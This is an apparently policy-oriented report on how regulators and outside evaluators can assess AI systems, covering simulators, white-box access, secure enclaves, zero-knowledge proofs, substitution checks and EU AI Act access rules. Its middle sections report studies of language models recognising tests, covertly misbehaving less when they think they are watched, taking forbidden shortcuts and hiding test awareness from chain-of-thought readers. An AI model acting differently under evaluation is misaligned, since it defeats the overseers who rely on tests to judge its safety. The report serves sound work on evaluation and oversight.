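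A general-purpose language model is much harder to cover, because no short list of statements describes everything people might type into it. Assessors test it on sample tasks instead. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed for failure on those tasks to count as evidence of safety: the assessors have thought of every way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the sample task is also unable to do the dangerous one, and the assessors have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since experts can imagine what a criminal would try. They see no current way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human considered. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend the assumptions, and this seems sensible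 for robots too.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

A product can also pass a test because it detects that it is being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in nearly half a million diesel cars that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted installing the software and later said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

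The fraud came to light because researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013, using portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit, although both cars passed in the laboratory. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit.

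The researchers did not read any of the cars' software, so the case shows that behavioural testing can succeed if some of it takes place in ordinary use. Three cars were enough because the difference between their behaviour in tests and in ordinary use was very large and appeared on most trips. Rarer differences are much harder to detect. If a robot yielded to every simulated ambulance but failed to yield to one real ambulance in 500, a county assessing it would have to observe about 1,500 real encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

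The measurements also did not show the cause. Regulators pressed Volkswagen for more than a year, and the company blamed technical problems before it admitted what the software did.

In response, European regulators have required new types of car since September 2017 to meet emissions limits in traffic as well as in the laboratory. A county could cheaply run a similar check by buying a robot through the usual channels, without telling the maker, and comparing its behaviour on the street with the capability model.

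### Language models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect the test. Language models can pick up the ability in training without anyone intending it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful recent measurement of how well language models recognise tests. It showed 12 models 746 records of interactions with language models, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether the exchange served a real task or measured performance, and the share of "test" answers became the record's score. The *AUROC* is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real exchange, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of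 the three closed-source companies did better than its predecessors. Using different records, Needham and colleagues (2025) had reported AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they consider whether they are being tested unprompted, or act on the answer. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the method also relies on the models answering honestly. The choice of records matters too, since all the models they compared judged exchanges written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by other models.

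Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an assessor only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is conflicting. One way to find out is to alter what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, reports an experiment of this kind that Apollo ran with OpenAI. The researchers edited the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a simpler method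 with two of Anthropic's models, adding a sentence to the task that said it was part of a benchmark.

| Model | Change | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Removed reasoning about being in a test | Covert actions | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| o3 | Inserted such reasoning | Covert actions | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Said it was a benchmark | Taking a forbidden shortcut | 57% | 53% |
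| Claude Fable 5.2 | Said it was a benchmark | Taking a forbidden shortcut | 34% | 7% |

In both experiments, models behaved better when they had reason to think someone was testing them. The Fable 5.2 result is striking, but it comes from one test environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, in which an agent on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed their results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The models with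 the largest gaps between tests and real use also misjudged the test's purpose most often.

A model that misunderstands what a safety test is about can seem more dangerous than it is. An assessor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks.

Adding the sentence about the benchmark requires only black-box access, so any assessor could run the same comparison. A large change in behaviour is a clear warning, but the absence of change is ambiguous, because the sentence would add no information if the model had already recognised the test. Hsu and Arnesen could find out more because OpenAI has records of real use.

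The companies don't always publish what an outsider would need to know. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But the company said almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

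At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement on whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions this case and calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of any behavioural instrument. It also cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do.

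### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness always affects the results of black-box tests. It argues that reading the chain of thought is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. When Anthropic examined the activations of the model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, whereas the model mentioned it in 0.8 per cent.

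Researchers with white-box access can also suppress the internal signal and see what the model does without it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from its report, reproduced in the online discussion *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one such signal led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects.

Apollo Research therefore asks for:

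- the unedited chain of thought
- permission to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- the activations
- versions in which the evaluator can turn down the signal for test awareness, wherever the developer uses these itself.

It would also give outside testers access equivalent to whatever the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside testers don't need it.

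The experiments with o3 and Opus 4.6 show that an assessor who saw only prompts and answers could have underestimated how often those models misbehave. This is a good reason to want more than black-box access for questions about deception. However, Apollo Research would benefit from such access, and its assumption that awareness of being tested always affects results is stronger than the evidence supports.

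Even with white-box access, researchers still need records of real use. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that they can validate an internal probe for test awareness only with data from deployment. Without that data, they know only how the probe behaves in tests, and they wanted the probe so that they wouldn't have to rely on tests.

Developers can also make tests that are closer to real use than invented tasks are. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a simulator that starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and lets the new model continue them. But only the developer has these conversations. Outsiders could use public collections instead, though OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not produce the same failures as current private ones, because people now use AI differently.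 A regulator could ask developers to run its tests on their private conversations, but would then depend on them to report the results correctly.

Evaluation awareness is less of a worry for a narrow robot. A conventional planning program does not detect tests unless somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did. A trained neural network may respond differently to simulated images, but that is a problem of simulator fidelity, which repeat runs on a closed street can reveal. If the robot's maker installs a language model to plan its deliveries, the findings above begin to apply to the robot too.

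### Finding the cause of a failure

When a test reveals a failure, somebody has to work out the cause. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits miss failures, mislead auditors about their causes and offer little help in fixing them. Their evidence for these claims varies in strength.

The evidence that black-box audits miss failures is good, especially for systems that interpret images. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the image to cause a mistake, which works much better than an unguided search. The advantage is less clear for language models. Casper and colleagues grant that some black-box methods are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. Researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on a model with public weights and then trying them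 on the closed models. An assessor without access to a product's internals can do the same if a similar open model exists.

Research shows that common methods of explaining a black-box decision by varying the inputs and watching the output often fail to identify what caused it. Language models' explanations of their answers also tend not to match how the models reached them. A system can even pass simple statistical tests for discrimination when its reasoning is biased.

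The first of these criticisms applies less to an assessor who controls a simulator, because they can change one circumstance at a time and repeat the run. The interrogation method can tell in this way whether a truck really has to start from a blue depot. But the method finds only causes outside the system. In Bramblett and colleagues' tests, the robot arm often failed to put the green block on the yellow one because its object detector confused the two when they were close together. An assessor could have learned from behaviour alone that the arm fails when the blocks are close, but not whether the detector or the language model was at fault. Finding that out would have required testing the parts separately, which, as Casper and colleagues note, black-box access does not allow.

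The argument about repair is the weakest of the three for a regulator's purposes. The robot's maker does the repairs, and it has all the access it needs. The county has to know whether the repair worked, and it can check by rerunning the failed test with small variations, in case the maker has fixed only the case in the report. Casper and colleagues have evidence that training a model on its failures can leave the underlying problem in place. They also cite studies in which a small amount of further training removed most of a language model's safety measures. These studies show that the safeguards were shallow, but not that engineers with white-box access would have built deeper ones.

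They call methods for interpreting a model's internals imperfect, and say that nobody yet knows how to apply a thorough analysis to large models. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users' political views. Testing can only produce more conversations in which it didn't. Showing that the model's internal state contains no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence. But if the auditor's program fails to find such information, that doesn't show it is absent, since a better program might find it.

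### Whether approval should depend on internal evidence

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 conference, takes the opposing view that regulators don't need to understand a system to decide whether people may use it. It compares AI systems with surgeons. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to take away a licence, rather than on a theory of how a surgeon's brain works. The paper argues that internal evidence is unnecessary where someone can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it.

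Its main evidence for the gap between understanding and control comes from a clinical study by Basu and colleagues. The researchers could detect information about hazards inside a language model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it, but their internal methods could not correct the errors. This is a good argument against expecting interpretability to fix models, but a much weaker one against giving assessors access. If the internals contained signs of hazards that the answers left out, an assessor who could see both would have learned more than the answers alone showed.

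The paper also concedes that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. Apollo Research wants access for this purpose. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many systems raise the question of deception, as a frontier language model does but a delivery robot with a conventional planner normally doesn't.

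In place of an internal explanation, the paper would require six things before anyone uses a system in a sensitive field: a defined area of use, an independent check on the outputs, monitoring, a named person or body responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing approval. If one is missing, strength in the others can't make up for it:

VC = min(v₁, …, v₆)

where each v is 1 if the requirement is met and 0 if it is not. A capability model would help with the first two. The county would still have to collect incident reports, make a company answerable, give residents somewhere to complain, and decide in advance how many blocked ambulances would end the permit.

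Existing practice falls well short of this. The paper cites a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States (9 per cent) had a planned study of their performance after sale. The comparison with surgeons is also imperfect, because a bad surgeon harms only their own patients, whereas a fault in one model can appear on the same day in every hospital that uses it. Monitoring therefore has to work faster for models than for surgeons.

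### Questions for a robot and for a general-purpose model

The evidence supports different answers for the two kinds of system. The table applies to an assessor who has a good simulator and can also observe the robot on the street.

| Question | Delivery robot | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do this task? | Yes, a few successful runs show it | A success shows that it can. A failure may mean that the assessor asked badly or the model held back |
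| How often does it fail in these situations? | Behaviour gives an estimate, within the errors of the simulator | Behaviour gives an estimate for the test, which may not match real use |
| Which circumstances make it fail? | The assessor can vary them one at a time | Sometimes, but there are far too many to vary |
| Which part of the system is at fault? | Behaviour rarely shows this | Behaviour rarely shows this, and the model's own account is unreliable |
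| Does it act differently when nobody is testing it? | Street tests reveal large differences | Only records of real use can show it |
| Is there no situation in which it causes serious harm? | Only for the situations the vocabulary describes, if the method's assumptions hold | No |
| Has someone hidden a trigger in it? | No, unless the trigger is common in use | No, unless the trigger is common in use |

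Developers of general-purpose models also supplement tests with other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke failures, and explains the limits of each. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations*, sorts the claims that evaluations usually test into three kinds, none of which amounts to a claim that the model is safe: whether a model can plausibly show a given capability, how well its safeguards resist a given attack, and how different models compare under the same conditions.

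A regulator can assess a language model more easily by approving one use at a time, as *The Open-Box Fallacy* recommends. If a county uses a model only to sort residents' complaints about robots into ten categories, staff can check a sample of its decisions every week, and the model's internals hardly matter. But the same model may be able to help someone break into the robots' control system, and staff can't find that out by checking how well it sorts complaints.

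## Inspecting internals without disclosing them

An assessor may want to read such a model's activations or train it further to find out whether it could help with a break-in. The developer can allow this without handing over the weights by letting the assessor work at its offices, running the assessor's analysis on its own servers, or putting both sides' material on hardware that neither can look into. Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove that a computation was correct while keeping the developer's data private.

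### Supervised work and clean teams

In the simplest arrangement, the assessor brings the questions, works on the developer's computers in a supervised room at its offices, and leaves with findings but no files. Casper and colleagues give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 people from about 80 countries to inspect nuclear facilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards from other industries, including escorts, staff screening and accounts that expire automatically.

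Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem, because they need to examine each other's secrets before they know whether the deal will go through. Brundage and colleagues describe how these companies use a *clean team*, whose members may read the confidential material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. For a delivery robot, the clean team could be two engineers who read the maker's code and tell the county only whether it contains an override mode.

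The county would have to trust the engineers' judgement, since it could not check the code itself, and the maker would have to trust them to keep what they learned confidential. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who assess several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. But Casper and colleagues point out that developers already run this risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

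Working on site also leaves the developer in control of the computers, so the developer could watch the tests or substitute another model, as it could if the assessor sent queries to its servers.

The main cost is skilled people's time, on both sides. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a mostly black-box audit of a leading AI developer, lasting a few weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000. An audit with partial access to internals over several months might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous full access several million dollars a year. A county could not afford these sums to license a few dozen robots, though reading a robot's code should take much less work than auditing an AI company.

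### Running the assessor's analysis remotely

The assessor can also send a program for the developer to run on the real model. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box access* if the assessor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. The developer can supply a mock model with the same format so that the assessor can write and test the program before sending it.

A careless interface could still give the weights away. A typical layer of a neural network computes

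y_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j

where the x_j are the incoming activations, the w_ij are the weights and the y_i are the results. If the interface returned each product w_ij · x_j along with x_j, the assessor could work out the weight by division. If it returned only the x_j and the totals, the assessor would need more runs, but not many. For a layer with 4,096 incoming activations, 4,096 independent sets of inputs would be enough to solve for every weight.

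Casper and colleagues warn about the first of these leaks and want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request. They think sharing a small part of the weights would probably be harmless, so a ban on releasing any weights would be both too strict and too weak.

Reading a large model's internals no longer takes long. *vLLM-Lens*, a software library from the AI Security Institute, can record a model's residual stream, the main flow of values between its layers, while the model runs. In tests on five models, an evaluation took about two minutes on Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), under four and a half minutes on Kimi-K2.5 (a trillion parameters), and under six minutes on GLM 5, the slowest. The library covers only the residual stream, so other kinds of analysis need different tools.

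The assessor has to trust the developer to run the program on the right model and return the true results. The developer also sees the program, so it learns what the assessor is looking for.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The chip also issues an *attestation*, a signed report that identifies the software in the enclave by its *hash*. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the report also includes a value chosen by whoever requested it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

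Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use an enclave to test a secret model on secret questions:

1. One side starts the enclave, and both check the attestation.
2. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The assessor uploads the questions and the scoring code.
3. Each side reviews the other's code, in which secret passages may be blacked out. Software checks that the hidden passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
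4. After both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they have agreed should receive it.

The side that starts the enclave can switch it off but gets no other privileges. Both sides have to trust the chipmaker, whose secret keys make the attestation believable, and assume it won't conspire with the cloud company that runs the computer.

A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British institute used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, of which only 71 seconds was computing time.

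In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

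*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, says that the company can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stays private. The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues shows that this claim is too strong. The model depended on proprietary components that Google could not remove in time, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine it to approved functions. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, but it still had to trust Google to some extent not to look at the questions.

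The pilot was also a black-box test, since AVERI judged the model by its answers. It protected the questions better than an ordinary interface would, but gave no new evidence about the model's internals.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried an enclave for that purpose. It used *vLLM-Lens* to record the activations of GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma (Tanya Verma, not Pulkit Verma of the interrogation papers) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026), on the blog of Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave. The trial shows that the method works on a very large model. They don't report that GLM's developer took part, so it doesn't show that a company would agree to the method.

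### What an enclave adds to the running time

| Test | Processor | Cost of using the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of language models | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% lower speed |
| Ordinary use, well-configured software | Nvidia B200 | 1–3% lower speed |
| Ordinary use, standard software | Nvidia B200 | 30–40% lower speed |
| Ordinary use of GLM-5.1 | Eight Nvidia H200s | 6.7% more time |
| Recording the activations of GLM-5.1 | Eight Nvidia H200s | 33.4% more time |

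The H100 figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), and the B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for an enclave company, but they also report a high figure for standard software, which makes the low one more believable.

Recording activations takes longer because the library has to turn off a shortcut that lets the graphics processor replay a stored sequence of instructions. The main processor then sends the instructions one at a time, and the enclave makes each exchange slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for what seems to be a smaller model. A run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the activations recorded, and 2.168 seconds with recording inside an enclave. Most of the extra time comes from recording the activations, so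 an assessor would face that delay even without an enclave.

Older figures are much worse. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave without a graphics processor, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text). That is about 48 times the cost of running the uncompressed model on a graphics processor without an enclave. The newer trials have largely removed this extra cost, and Trask, Messing and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

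An enclave protects its inputs but does not limit what the approved results reveal. If both sides approve a program that outputs every activation, the assessor may be able to calculate weights from them. Pour Demain's design therefore controls what leaves the enclave. *Auditor in a box* discusses another option, in which a trusted language model inside the sealed environment replaces a human intermediary. The model could read both sides' secrets and report only its conclusion, but either side might try to manipulate it.

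The hardware can also fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on enclaves, some of which use side effects of the computation to reveal secrets. If a model is spread over many processors, the timing of messages between them may also leak information.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that binds the developer to them without disclosing them. The assessor then sends the model a question, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The assessor has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chipmaker.

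The assessor can't tell from the proof alone why the model gave its answer. To learn about the model's internals, the assessor would need a proof of the result of an analysis, for example that an agreed probe found no sign of test awareness in the activations. This is possible in principle, since a proof can cover any computation, but it adds to an already heavy workload.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to generate a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it for Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards. For the 13-billion-parameter version, *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds per *forward pass*, the computation that produces the next token. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. *DiFR* also cites an estimate of 23 days for commitments, but this assumes a new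 set for every token. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that a developer can reuse a commitment to the weights and needs new ones only for the activations.

An assessor could save time by asking for proofs of only a random sample of forward passes. Suppose a developer secretly uses another model for 1 per cent of the passes. If the developer has to commit to all its outputs before learning which ones the assessor will check, 299 proofs give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the substitution. With zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter model, these proofs would take about 32 hours.

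Researchers are trying to make the proofs faster. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by layer so that many computers can share it, but the total computation stays the same. Each layer's proof is a few kilobytes. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* cuts checking to about 12 milliseconds by examining a few paths through the network. It rests on weaker assumptions than cryptography does, and it discloses the activations and weights along those paths, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof.

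*zkLLMPoT* extends the idea to training, which could let a developer prove how it made a model without revealing the data. Its timings cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they are sums of separately timed operations, not measurements of complete training runs.

A pavement robot's neural network may be thousands of times smaller than these models, so proofs should require much less computation. However, a valid proof doesn't show that the input was genuine. The maker could prove that its software brakes correctly for an ambulance picture that the robot's camera never took.

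### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

Every kind of assessment so far, including a black-box test, can give accurate results for the wrong system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this problem for language models that customers use over the internet. A provider may replace the advertised model with a cheaper one for some or all requests. It may also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

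The simplest safeguard is a signed fingerprint, or hash, of the file the laboratory tested. An inspector later compares it with the hash of the file in a robot on the street. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files match by accident is negligible. The comparison must cover the settings too, since a setting caused most of the wind farms' lost output in South Australia. Harmless updates also change the hash, so somebody has to decide which changes require a new test.

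A hash check can fail if the inspector gets the hash from the robot's own software, because that software can be programmed to report the approved hash even when a different file is running. Customers have the same problem when the software runs on the developer's server, because they can't see which file is running there.

Hardware attestation deals with this because the chip, not the software under test, reports the hash. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the model's hash to the test and its result. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks the hash and runs the model only if the hash matches. Each answer comes with evidence that the tested model produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident.

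This detects any change to the files that the chip measures, as long as nobody has broken the hardware. It does not cover requests that the developer answers outside the enclave. For robots, the maker would have to install a suitable chip in every unit.

Schnabl and colleagues also let a developer test a compressed copy of a model and prove that it came from the full model. They regard the result as a valid approximation, but the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9 per cent. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in, so compression may not explain the whole gap. A regulator should insist on a test of the version that people will use.

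Statistical comparison needs no special hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model:

z = (S − μ) / σ

S is the answer's surprise value, which is higher when the advertised model would be less likely to write that answer. μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of S for that model's own answers at a given *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. A legitimate change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stay unusual at every temperature. The software counts the answers whose z stays above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

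This works better the more often the provider substitutes another model. In an invented example, suppose 0.5 per cent of honest answers and 20 per cent of the substitute's answers score above 3, and the alarm goes off when at least 11 of 1,000 answers do. An honest provider would trigger it about 1.4 per cent of the time. A provider that substitutes one answer in ten would produce about 24 or 25 high scores on average, and the assessor would almost certainly catch it. If it substituted only one in a hundred, it would produce about seven and be caught only about one time in ten.

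*API-TAIL* used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services and six substitute models. The advertised models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, have public weights, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves. For a closed model, the developer would have to supply the surprise values, or an enclave would have to calculate them.

The same approach works for robots, with behaviour in place of text. Suppose one robot yields in 90 per cent of crossings and another yields in 80 per cent. An assessor needs about 200 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

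| Method | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint | Any change to the file that the inspector reads | A different file that is actually running |
| Hardware attestation | Any change to the files that the chip measures | Use outside the enclave, and attacks on the hardware |
| Statistical comparison | Frequent or large differences in output | Rare substitutions, and differences that the chosen questions don't bring out |

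A regulator that distrusts chipmakers has another option for data centres, though it would be far too elaborate for delivery robots. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that record network traffic and separate hardware that repeats computations to check them. Guards and inspectors would make sure that the wiring was correct.

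### Comparison with simulator access

| Arrangement | Evidence gained | Secrets exposed | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator access alone | What the agent does in chosen situations | Behaviour, and possibly enough logs to imitate it | Building the simulator and the vocabulary | Works for small test environments, and simulation is already part of vehicle approval |
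| On-site work or a clean team | Code, internals and documents | Whatever the visitors see and remember | Expert time on both sides | Established in other industries |
| Remote analysis | Internals that the interface covers | Results, which may reveal weights | Building the interface and reviewing requests | Tools exist for very large models, but a secure interface is harder |
| Secure enclave | Whatever analysis both sides approve | Approved results | Legal agreements and code review | One commercial model tested by its answers, and activations recorded in a separate trial |
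| Zero-knowledge proof | That a fixed model produced an answer | Almost nothing beyond the answer | Computing time | Too slow for long answers from large models |

Secure enclaves are the most promising of these for language models, because they can protect both the weights and the questions with a modest loss of speed. Companies and regulators still have to agree on what the enclave may release. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

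For a delivery robot with a conventional planner, the county probably gains more from a better simulator than from access to the robot's internals. An enclave could still help by running the simulator and the robot's control software together, so that the maker's code stays secret and the county's laboratory doesn't have to send its test scenarios to the maker's servers. The trials described above used text prompts, so somebody would first have to show that a simulator and a robot's software run properly in an enclave.

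## What the law lets regulators and outside evaluators see

A secure enclave can protect a developer's weights, but the developer has to agree to use it. Unless a law or permit requires more, the developer can refuse, or offer an assessor a few days with the public version of its product. European Union regulators can compel access to some AI systems and models, while the main American state laws on advanced AI rely on what developers publish about themselves.

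### Source code as the last step

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems, such as tools for screening job applicants and AI that performs safety functions in certain products. National market surveillance authorities check these systems once they are on sale. Article 74, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the *provider*, usually the developer, to give these authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. The article mentions programming interfaces only as a way to reach these documents and data remotely, not as a way to question the system.

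An authority that wants the source code has to give reasons. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and it must already have exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

Some products need approval before sale from a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess them. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes how it proceeds:

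1. It examines the documentation and, where relevant, the data.
2. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests.
3. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it runs adequate tests itself.
4. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if it has exhausted all other reasonable means *and* they have proved insufficient.

Article 74 has "or" where Annex VII has "and", so its condition is slightly easier for a market surveillance authority to meet. However, Article 74 gives access to the source code, which normally doesn't contain a neural network's weights, whereas Annex VII gives access to the trained model. An authority that obtained only the code of a robot's vision system would learn little about which ambulances the robot recognises.

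Simulator tests fit into the third step, but the order of the steps works badly for faults that tests can't reveal. If a system behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the clean results give the authority no reason to call testing insufficient. The authority would need other evidence, such as an incident report, a tip from an employee or research showing that the test method misses this kind of fault.

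The authorities can also examine a product without the developer's cooperation. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 lets them buy it under a false identity, inspect it and reverse-engineer it, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely where appropriate. An inspector could take out an ordinary subscription to an AI agent and test it without the company knowing which customer was the regulator.

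### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission requested, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

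| Provision | Who gets access | What they can reach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Documents and data, then source code | Applies, but the requirements it serves start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| Annex VII | Notified bodies | Documents and data, then the trained model | Starts with the high-risk requirements |
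| Article 75a | The Commission's AI Office | AI systems under its supervision, and explanations of them | Applies |
| Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | General-purpose models, through an interface or more deeply | Applies, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

Regulators can therefore make almost no use of Article 74's power to demand source code at present, because it exists to check requirements that nobody has to meet yet. Even after 2027, many developers won't need an outside assessment before they sell a product. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, so developers of recruitment tools, for example, will assess their own systems.

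A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

The Omnibus removed machinery, which would probably include a delivery robot, from the list of products that the Act's high-risk rules cover directly. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. The Commission does not have to copy Article 74, so access to a robot's code will depend on general product law. The 2019 regulation already lets authorities demand access to a product's embedded software when they need it to assess compliance.

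The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would normally include an agent sold by the company that trained its language model. The Office can order access to such a system without first exhausting other tests, although the conditions for source code still apply. It can also enter business premises and impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay, which is up to about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. For now, the Office can use these powers to enforce rules that already apply, such as the bans on certain practices.

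### Access to general-purpose models

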